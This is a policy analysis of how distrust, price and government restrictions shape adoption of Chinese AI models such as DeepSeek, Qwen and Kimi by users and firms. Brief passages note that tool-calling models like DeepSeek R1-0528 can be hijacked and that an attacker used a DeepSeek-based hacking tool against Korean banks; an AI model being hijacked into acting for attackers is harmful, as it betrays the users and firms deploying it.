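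Microsoft is not a neutral source, because it competes with DeepSeek and has banned its employees from using it. It had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success, though. Microsoft's figures probably miss people who use DeepSeek's weights through another company's product. A large share can also mean few users. If 8% of a country's people use AI, a 12% share is only about 1% of the population.

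The blocking of rivals seems to explain DeepSeek's highest shares better than distrust of American AI does. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT's net trust in Russia was +13, slightly higher than in Britain and well above Canada, so distrust would not explain why DeepSeek does better in Russia than in Britain. Blocking can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's share is twice as high in Cuba as in Iran.

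In the African countries, price and convenience are more likely reasons. Microsoft credits DeepSeek's growth in developing countries to its free chatbot and open models, and found that use was often higher where DeepSeek was the default chatbot on phones. Distrust of American AI is an unlikely cause, since ChatGPT's average net trust was higher in the three African countries that Morning Consult tracks (Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa) than on any other continent. These are not the countries where DeepSeek did best, so the comparison is rough. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) similarly describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

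The evidence from Europe and North America is harder to interpret. A 2025 survey by the University of South Carolina found that 83% of American AI users used ChatGPT and that DeepSeek's launch had not significantly changed which tools people chose. Distrust of China could explain this, but so could habit. A free app is also less attractive to people who already have ChatGPT's free version. Several governments had restricted DeepSeek by then, which may have put off some users.

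Software developers on OpenRouter have adopted Chinese models much more readily, but many of them could access those models through American hosts, an option that DeepSeek's app doesn't offer.

### When does distrust predict use?

In Public First's poll, 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust American models, and most of those people used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Distrust could still reduce use, but we would need the usage rate among everyone else to tell. For example, if 60% of the people who distrust American models used one, compared with 85% of everyone else, most of them would still be users, but distrust could be keeping away a quarter of them or more.

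Distrust may keep people from starting to use AI more than it makes them quit. In the South Carolina survey, lack of trust was the main reason people gave for avoiding ChatGPT. Nationally, Morning Consult found that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, even though average trust in AI brands had fallen since October 2025. The share who said they did not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

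Trust can also follow use. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of users by about 15 percentage points in a year, and trust in both rose at the same time. If people come to trust what they use, DeepSeek may score poorly in the United States partly because few Americans have tried it.

How much distrust reduces a model's use probably depends most on the available alternatives. A German who distrusts DeepSeek can use ChatGPT instead and lose almost nothing, but one who distrusts OpenAI has a harder choice. The strongest alternatives are also American or are Chinese, and a European one such as Mistral's may be less capable. The same amount of distrust should therefore lead more Germans to avoid DeepSeek than to avoid OpenAI. Distrust of DeepSeek should have less effect on its use in Russia, where ChatGPT is hard to get.

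More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country. Few can do so, because the most popular chatbots are foreign in most of the countries polled. People who distrust a model also can't avoid it if they don't know they are using it. Someone in Japan who avoids DeepSeek's app may still use DeepSeek's weights through Rakuten's model.

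## How do companies act on distrust of a provider's country?

Companies have more ways than consumers to act on distrust. They can choose who hosts a model, test it before using it and keep a second model ready. Most companies tell researchers that a product's country of origin affects what they buy. Yet American companies send a large share of their work on OpenRouter to Chinese models. In the best-documented cases, companies treated a model's origin as a risk to manage and used the model anyway.

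### What managers say

For Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consultancy surveyed 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries in August and September 2025.

| Answer | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Factor a product's country of origin into choosing a vendor | 77% |
| At least moderately concerned about relying on foreign-owned AI | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about it | 22% |
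| Build their AI systems mainly with local vendors | 58% |

The 22% is probably the best measure of strong distrust, because the other 44 points of the 66% are companies with only moderate concern. Deloitte asked about computing services and AI technology together, so the figures include both companies worried about American data centres and companies worried about Chinese models.

Deloitte doesn't publish the question behind the 77%. In its summary, it calls the location of AI development a "key factor" for these companies, but in the main text it says only that they factor it into their decisions. The weaker wording would include a company that checks where a model comes from and buys it anyway.

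The 58% is weak evidence of distrust. Americans made up 37% of the sample, and an American company gives up little by buying locally, because the strongest closed models are American. Deloitte surveyed nobody in China. Only 11% of companies in the Americas rely on foreign products for most of their AI, compared with 32% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Even 32% looks low for a region with few strong models of its own, perhaps because some companies there count a local software firm as their vendor even when its product runs on an American model.

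A former telecoms executive told Deloitte that many international customers were "adamant we use an in-country infrastructure", and that state-run companies were especially sceptical of foreign products. The executive's firm was offering some of them a small language model built in their own country. The executive didn't say which countries' suppliers these customers wanted to avoid.

### What American companies use

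In July 2026 CNBC reported that US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The share had been 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

Other figures are higher. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg estimate of about 60%, and another of 63% for the first week of July. But *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found 60% of American requests in August went to open-weight models from all countries, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share that month was therefore below 60%. CNBC's numbers nearly match the ones The Decoder gave for all of OpenRouter's customers, so one of the two may have mislabelled them. The Chinese share of American traffic last summer was probably between a third and three-fifths.

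Price is the main attraction. In August, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, about 36 times as much, according to Fortune (2026). But V4 Flash is a small model, and GPT-5.5 was a flagship. The larger V4-Pro cost about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5. CAISI's tests contradict Fortune's claim that V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 have comparable benchmark results.

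GLM-5.2 may offer a fairer comparison. Quartz reported that it came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a prominent test of agents and cost about a fifth as much. All these prices are for hosted models. Uren notes that the congressional investigators did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself.

A buyer also needs to know whether the low prices will last. DeepSeek's paid interface had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Fortune, so the company charged more for access than it cost to provide. It still lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, because its gross profit didn't cover other costs, such as research. DeepSeek could keep its prices low as long as investors keep covering its losses.

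### Why the survey and the token figures can both be right

Deloitte ran its survey before most of the growth on OpenRouter, and it counted companies, while OpenRouter counts tokens. If nine companies each send 1 billion tokens to American models and a tenth sends 6 billion to a Chinese one, Chinese models process 40% of the tokens, although 90% of the companies avoid them.

Few companies use marketplaces like OpenRouter. Ramp, an American expense-management company, tracks its business customers' AI spending. In July 2026, 6.1% of the customers that paid for AI paid for a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese-developed models, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

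Ramp's 6.1% figure excludes self-hosting, so it is a low estimate of how many companies use open-weight models. Uren reports that the congressional investigators thought spending data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for the same reason.

A company that uses a Chinese model can also truthfully tell Deloitte that it builds with local vendors. Airbnb, an American home-rental company, runs Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through an American service provider and has never paid Alibaba for it.

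### Do 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models?

This claim goes back to Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In August 2025 the press quoted his guess that there was an 80% chance that a start-up pitching to the firm was using a Chinese open-source model. People online soon turned this into a claim that 80% of new American start-ups used such models.

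a16z has since given a narrower version, in which 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. This leaves out everyone who builds only on closed models, and it describes developers, who may not work for start-ups or live in the United States. If a quarter of start-ups built on open-weight models, for example, 80% of that quarter would be 20% of all start-ups. The original figure was also one investor's impression of the companies that approached one firm.

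### Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor and Harvey

Much of what the public knows about individual companies comes from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), who published their findings on 20 November. The Republican chairmen of both committees want fewer companies to use Chinese models. But the committees relied on the companies' own documents and briefings, and the companies had good reason to describe their precautions favourably.

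Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In May 2026 he defended the choice, calling Qwen "fast and cheap", Global Times reported. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told the House committees investigating it that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

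Of these companies, the food-delivery company DoorDash is known to have tried the most Chinese models. Its engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. That threshold is low, so the 25 families could be a small part of DoorDash's AI work. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that a DoorDash co-founder said an internal system sends some of its tasks to Moonshot's Kimi.

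Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its popular programming tool Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, customers who distrusted Chinese models could not have known to avoid Composer 2. Cursor has since told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. SpaceX bought Anysphere in 2026, and the two companies are developing SpaceX's Grok models together, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi.

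The legal software company Harvey adapted the Chinese model Kimi K3 to make Tenet, its first in-house model for legal work. Harvey had built its product on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that Harvey was paying a rival each time it used one of these models for a customer, and that OpenAI is also one of its investors. Harvey's choice suggests that a company can worry more about depending on an American competitor than about building on Chinese weights.

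The Next Web also wrote that Harvey had used Chinese weights for confidential client work. But Harvey describes Tenet as a research preview that is not yet in production, and says it used no customer data in training. On Harvey's own benchmark of long legal tasks, Tenet fully completed almost twice as many as the original K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. This implies that Tenet still failed to fully complete about four in five tasks.

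Fortune reported in August that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, would move document-review tasks from Claude to Thomson-1, its new model based on Qwen.

### How companies reduce the risk

The most common precaution is to run the models on hosts in the United States. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) found many start-ups paying hosts such as Featherless and OpenRouter to keep user data in the country. On OpenRouter, this works only if the customer excludes Chinese hosts. The House committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

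Companies also commonly retrain models, but mostly for reasons other than distrust of the provider's country. Harvey and Airbnb retrained theirs to do particular jobs better or more cheaply. Political slant can remain after retraining, as it did in the Japanese model built on Qwen, so a company that wants to remove it has to test for it afterwards.

Some companies limit Chinese models to work where their origin matters little. SmartBear, which sells software-testing tools, is trying open-weight models on technical jobs such as choosing which tool to call next. Its head of AI, Fitz Nowlan, told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that political beliefs probably wouldn't taint such work much. But apart from any political slant, a model that calls tools can still be hijacked by the attacks that worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528.

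DoorDash addresses that problem more directly. It treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including any action the model proposes. It also checks model files against a digital fingerprint, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. Uren finds these precautions reassuring and argues that companies should take similar care with AI from any country.

The last precaution is to have a replacement ready. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models elsewhere almost immediately, but that replacing a model that is part of a larger system could take up to six months. Harvey has built specialised tools on models from three Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba). Using several developers protects Harvey if one of them changes its licence or stops releasing weights, but not if the US government restricts all Chinese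 models.

The possibility of US sanctions has kept some companies from committing fully to Chinese models. Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, told Arab News in *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025) that the company was considering Qwen but didn't want to be trapped if the US government imposed sanctions on Alibaba. He also thought some clients might be uncomfortable with Chinese AI.

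Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, takes a harsher view. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will "as always" ignore security problems to get a lower initial cost. The safeguards DoorDash describes don't fit that prediction. But DoorDash is a large company that knew Congress was investigating it, and a small start-up with no security team may well behave as Montgomery expects.

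### Regulated companies and start-ups

In August 2026 Scott Likens, who leads AI engineering at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Kharazian of Ramp described the growth in spending on these models as "marginal but meaningful", with spikes when a new Chinese model attracts attention. Likens probably speaks mainly to large companies, while OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, which helps explain why he and OpenRouter give such different impressions.

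Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, sees two main kinds of business interested in open models. Banks, hospitals and other regulated companies want to keep data on their own systems, while companies with successful AI products want to cut the cost of running them. The first group distrusts outside hosts in any country, which leads it towards open-weight models. Regulation doesn't necessarily rule out Chinese models. LaunchLemonade, which provides AI agents to regulated industries, told CNBC that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had become one of its five most used.

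Start-ups can move much faster. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, switched all its work from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. But price matters less to a company that spends little on AI and needs to build quickly. The founder of Comment.io told WNYC in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that a cheaper model wasn't worth two or three more weeks of fixing its mistakes. The founder also said Anthropic and OpenAI sell subscriptions at a large discount, which narrows the price gap for small users.

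Companies that sell software to other businesses also have to consider their customers' distrust. Tanium, a cybersecurity company, is testing Inkling, the American model from Thinking Machines. Its chief technology officer, Harman Kaur, told Kulp that Chinese models tend to perform better but wasn't sure Tanium wanted to offer them to customers.

### A buyer's calculation

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a closed model and can move all that work to an open-weight Chinese model that is 60% to 90% cheaper, the range an OpenRouter employee gave. The other costs here are invented for illustration, with an engineer costing $200,000 a year:

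- Moving the work takes one engineer six months, or $100,000.
- A host that guarantees American servers and reserved capacity charges an extra $100,000 a year.
- Reviewing the model's output and testing new versions takes half an engineer's time, or $100,000 a year.
- If a law, a sanction or a large customer forces the company to switch again, three engineers need six months, or $300,000.

| First year | 60% cheaper | 90% cheaper |
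|---|---|---|
| Saving on the model bill | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Moving, extra hosting and review | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Gain without a forced switch | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Forced switch at the end of the year | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Gain after a forced switch | $0 | $300,000 |

The company therefore breaks even after 12 months at the smaller discount, even if it then has to switch. At the larger discount, it needs about seven. In general, the number of months it needs is

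12(S + F)/(dB − R)

where S is the cost of moving, F is the cost of a forced switch, d is the discount, B is the old yearly bill and R is the yearly cost of extra hosting and review. A company that expects a ban within six months should stay with its closed model in either case. One that expects a ban in two years should move, unless it has other reasons not to.

If the company designs its system so that replacing the model costs $30,000, it breaks even in about four months at the smaller discount and about two at the larger. DoorDash's ability to move most of its work almost immediately is therefore worth a lot.

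The smaller discount could also easily shrink. A weaker model may need more attempts or longer reasoning to finish a task. If it uses 50% more tokens, a 60% discount falls to 40%, and the time to break even after a forced switch doubles to 24 months. Licence fees could also reduce the discount. Fortune reported in August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what American cloud companies earn from K3. If a host passed the full 30% on to its customers, a 60% discount would fall to about 43%.

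Heavy retraining changes the result even more. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months to train Tenet. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $880,000, excluding pay for lawyers and engineers. Our company would then need about 17 to 29 months to recover its costs, even without a forced switch. Harvey can justify this more easily because its annual revenue exceeds $350 million and it also hopes the model will do better legal work.

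A company with a small bill saves no money if it takes all these precautions. The extra hosting and review cost $200,000 a year, which cancels the saving on any bill below about $222,000 at the larger discount or $333,000 at the smaller one. A start-up that spends $100,000 a year could still save $60,000 to $90,000 by renting the model from an ordinary host and doing little extra checking. Small companies therefore have a financial incentive to use Chinese models in the riskier way.

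The calculation leaves out lost customers, which may be the largest cost for companies like Tanium. Losing distrustful customers who bring in $300,000 of profit a year would wipe out the first-year gain at the smaller discount. The disclosure rule that the Trump administration was considering in November would make such losses more likely, because customers could see which companies use Chinese models.

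## What do government restrictions do to adoption?

Governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's app and what their own staff and contractors may use. In early December 2026, an ordinary American company could still download DeepSeek's weights, run them and sell a product containing them. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how any restriction changed downloads, app use or companies' choices.

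| What the measure reaches | Examples | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An app or website | Italy's nationwide ban (early 2025) | Run the weights, or use them through another host |
| Government devices | Australia, Taiwan, South Korean ministries, several US agencies and states (from January 2025) | Use DeepSeek on private devices and in companies |
| Government contractors | US defence act for fiscal year 2026; US Homeland Security order (July 2026) | Use DeepSeek in work for other customers |
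| Companies that host or use the models | Liability order considered in 2025; disclosure plan reported in November 2026 (neither in force) | Everything, for now |
| The weights themselves | Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill (not law) | Everything, for now |

### Apps, devices and contracts

GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* distinguishes Italy's ban, which covered all citizens on privacy grounds, from those in Australia and Taiwan, which applied only to government-owned phones and computers. People in Australia, for example, could still use the app on their own devices. Other news reports group the three bans together. Neither type of ban stopped companies from running DeepSeek's weights.

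South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's intelligence agency said the app collected users' typing patterns, which could identify them, and sent the data to servers in China, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. Blocking the app on a work computer removes that risk there and causes little disruption, because officials can use another chatbot. The block doesn't affect officials' own phones or tools that include DeepSeek under another name.

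In the United States, the Pentagon's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of R1. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, as did states including Texas and Virginia, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025) lists two early proposals in Congress, one from a Democrat and a Republican in the House to ban DeepSeek on all federal devices, and one from Senator Josh Hawley to prohibit the import or use of any Chinese AI.

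Congress then passed a ban for the military. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 (reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies in which High-Flyer holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI to carry out a defence contract. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, security testing and essential missions.

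Other Chinese developers are in a less certain position. The act only requires the Secretary to *consider* guidance against AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and contractors have to comply only if the Secretary issues it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats AI from all these companies as already covered by the ban. A cautious contractor might therefore drop Qwen although the law doesn't require it to.

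The Pentagon also keeps a list of nearly 200 companies that it links to China's military. It can no longer sign contracts with them, and from 30 June 2027 it can't buy goods or services that include theirs, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report Quarterly National Security Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026). If a model counts as one of those goods or services, the 2027 rule will also bar the Pentagon from buying American software that contains a listed company's model.

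### The order against DeepSeek

The broadest rule in force is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order. DHS secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that day, but the public could not read it until 19 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). Contractors must check their own work and their subcontractors' for such products and report any they find within three business days.

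Agencies had 60 days from the order's signing to ask for an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The deadline passed about four weeks before the order became public, so a software supplier that first learned of the order in October was too late to ask its agency to apply.

DHS's objections to DeepSeek apply much more to its app than to its open weights. *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that DHS cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data it collects from account holders, and the prompts that federal employees might type. None of these concerns applies to a copy of the model running on an American server. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited was about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It could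 have made a stronger case against the models with CAISI's finding that R1-0528 is much easier to hijack than American models.

A broad rule still has a practical advantage, because a ban on every product containing DeepSeek is simpler to check than a ban on certain hosts. An agency that buys a finished product can't easily tell which model it contains or where that model runs. But the order names only one developer, so an agency that replaces DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen complies with the order and keeps most of the same risks. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

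The law behind the order, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers American companies. In March 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply-chain risk under the same law for the department's own purchases, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A designation therefore doesn't prove that the company's country is the problem, and a foreign government that replaced DeepSeek with Claude would be relying on a developer that the US government had also listed.

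### The sanctions threat over distillation

The American debate in 2026 began with an accusation of theft. In April, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts to distil closed American models in bulk. That month the White House called such efforts "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised a crackdown. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber-defence agency linked the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

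Much of the public evidence of distillation by Chinese developers comes from American developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. But several of them have reported similar campaigns, and US agencies have backed their claims. There is more disagreement about what the evidence implies. Distillation is a standard technique, and according to TechRepublic, the dispute is over the scale of the copying and the use of methods that may break a provider's terms. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese developers cope with scarce computing power, along with making their models more efficient. If that is right, stopping the copying would slow these developers without removing their models from the market.

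In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on 27 July and threatened countermeasures. By 20 November, American officials had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation.

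Sanctions would punish a developer for how it built its model, whoever hosts it. Supporters can fairly say that a company shouldn't profit from copying work on which others spent billions. But the effect on users would depend heavily on the licence. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, IANS reports. A sanction that only blocked payments and contracts would not affect either company. It would hurt a cloud company that sells Kimi K3, because Moonshot's licence requires such a company to sign a separate agreement. A sanction that also treated downloads as forbidden transactions would work as a ban on the weights.

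Export restrictions on a developer do not necessarily prevent adoption of its models. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but Americans can still download the models it publishes, and companies such as LaunchLemonade use GLM-5.2.

### The House inquiry and the argument about a ban

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened their investigation on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. They asked about the companies' choice of models and any contact with Chinese providers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They told Airbnb that companies like it were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (quoted in IANS, *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*).

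By the end of July the chairmen had softened their position. In a letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published in part, they accepted that Chinese models offer lower costs, more customisation and a way to avoid relying on a few closed providers. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses and for better American open-weight models.

They kept to that position in the report of 20 November. According to Smalley, its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairmen argue for acting early because a downloaded model can be adapted, renamed and passed into other products, which makes it harder to find and replace than a piece of equipment. That is a good argument for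 record-keeping, but the same difficulty would make a ban hard to enforce, especially against companies that don't know what their suppliers use.

American companies have mostly opposed a general ban. The large firms behind the July industry letter were joined by nearly 200 start-ups, which argued that losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the big closed developers. Anthropic would seem to gain most from a ban, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed one. He wants lower-risk open models to stay available, stronger evaluations for those that could cause serious harm, tighter chip controls, and action against mass distillation. These measures would still help Anthropic's business, though less directly than a ban.

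Restrictions on lawful users also do little to stop attackers. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen of the two House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers a year and a half earlier, but that could not have prevented the breaches. The case supports Amodei's concern about what developers release more than it supports limits on which models Airbnb may use.

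The inquiry's prospects are uncertain because the two Republican chairmen will lose their posts in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some of the recommendations may survive, since Republicans aren't alone in distrusting Chinese AI. If Congress passes a new law, it will most likely be as part of the year-end defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that leaders had agreed to attach three measures on China to the bill, but all three deal with chips and chipmaking equipment. The full text wasn't out, so it could still contain a clause on models.

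### Making companies disclose

On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

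Customers have trouble finding this out for themselves, as users of Cursor's Composer 2 did. Moolenaar welcomed the plan and noted that some risks remain even when an American company runs the model itself.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times, argued that companies might switch from affordable models to more expensive ones without offering a better service. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but his point is reasonable, and a company might well switch to avoid a fight over its reputation. Airbnb's answer to Reuters gives an idea of how firms would respond. The company said its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used a few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

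A plain label would treat Airbnb the same as a company that sends its customers' messages to Hangzhou. If the government wanted to inform customers, it would also ask who hosts the model and how the company tested it. But the reported aim was to discourage use, and a plain label would probably do that better because it leaves out facts that might reassure people.

No one knows how many customers would leave. Liu and colleagues' experiment with country labels could not measure this, because the participants had no other model to switch to. A business that sells to banks or government agencies would probably lose more customers than a food-delivery app.

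### When does a model stop being Chinese?

Every rule that goes beyond the app has to say which models it covers. Suppose that an American company wants to sell a product to a US agency. On a plain reading, the two main American rules would treat the product as follows:

| What is inside the product | Defence act, section 1532 | DHS order for civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro on an American host | Banned | Banned |
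| A model retrained from DeepSeek's weights | Unclear; it may be a "successor" | Banned |
| A model trained only on DeepSeek's answers | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| A model retrained from Moonshot's Kimi, such as Composer 2 | Allowed, unless the Secretary issues guidance | Allowed |

Some cases are uncertain because key words are undefined. The defence act bans any "successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, which would naturally mean V5 but could conceivably include another firm's derivative. Congress set an ownership threshold of 20% but did not specify how closely a model must descend from DeepSeek's to be covered. The DHS order is worded more broadly, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have issued DeepSeek orders with different definitions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). A company could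 therefore sell the same product legally to one part of the government and illegally to another.

No rule defines how much retraining makes a model new. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, which it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and that the model runs entirely on the company's own infrastructure. Running the model there settles where the data go, but retraining may not have removed slant, which persisted in Abeja's retrained model. Buyers would learn more from tests of the finished model than from knowing which model it was built on.

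Counting a model as Chinese because it was trained on a Chinese model's answers would lead to odd results. By the same standard, DeepSeek's V3 would be partly American, because its training data included answers from OpenAI's models, and so would every model whose developer distilled Claude. The rule would also be almost impossible to enforce. Reusing a model's weights leaves traces, such as the configuration files that revealed the origin of Rakuten's model, but answers mixed into trillions of training tokens leave very few.

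The right definition of a "Chinese model" depends on what the government is worried about. If the concern is data leaks, the definition should depend only on who hosts the model. If it is hidden behaviour or political slant, descent from a Chinese model is a reason to test, and the test results matter more than the label. If it is dependence on China, the definition should depend on whether the company could build its next version on a non-Chinese model. A single list of "Chinese models" is the easiest rule to write and check, but it addresses none of these concerns well.

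A bill of materials could at least record where a model came from without banning anything. TechRepublic recommends that companies record the source, version, licence, file fingerprints, host and owner of each model, including models adapted from others. This is easy for a company that downloads a model itself, but harder for one that buys software from a supplier who bought it from someone else.

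### Governments that build on foreign weights

While some governments were removing Chinese models, others were funding new models built from them. Geniac, Japan's national AI programme, helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which started from DeepSeek V3, and Abeja's Qwen-based model. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also started from Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire points out that countries without a leading developer have to build on other countries' models, which are increasingly Chinese.

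Adapting a Chinese open-weight model can be a sensible way to get sovereign AI. The government chooses where the model is hosted, adds training text in its own language and pays for only a fraction of the training. Japan and Singapore get a model that no foreign company can switch off, unlike a closed American model they rent. An American open-weight model would have given them the same control, and US rules now make the choice between the two matter for trade. Rakuten AI 3.0 falls within the plain wording of the DHS order, so a Japanese supplier that put it into software for an American civilian agency would be selling a banned product, even though Japan, a US ally, helped pay for the model.

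Beijing is trying to turn such use into influence. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire warns that an institution that can spread models abroad can also ration them. Rationing would affect only later versions, since nobody can withdraw the weights that Japan and Singapore already have.

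European governments have mainly targeted the DeepSeek app. Besides Italy's ban, France, Ireland and Belgium were considering limits on DeepSeek in February 2025, PYMNTS reported. European data law gives regulators a reason to act when an app sends personal data to China, but much less reason when a German company runs the same model's weights in Frankfurt. European governments that distrust both China and the United States could start with models from Mistral, a European company, though few developers on OpenRouter choose them.

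### Have restrictions changed what people use?

The device bans almost certainly stopped most officials from using DeepSeek at work, because they blocked the site. There is very little evidence about other effects of government restrictions on adoption.

Italy is the best place to test the effect of a ban, because its ban applied to the public. A researcher could compare DeepSeek's share of AI users there with its share in a similar country without a ban. For example, if the share fell from 4% to 1% in Italy and from 4% to 3% in Spain as excitement over R1 faded, the ban would explain about 2 points of Italy's 3-point fall. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. According to Microsoft's figures, DeepSeek's share is low across Europe and North America, which suggests that it had few users in Italy to lose.

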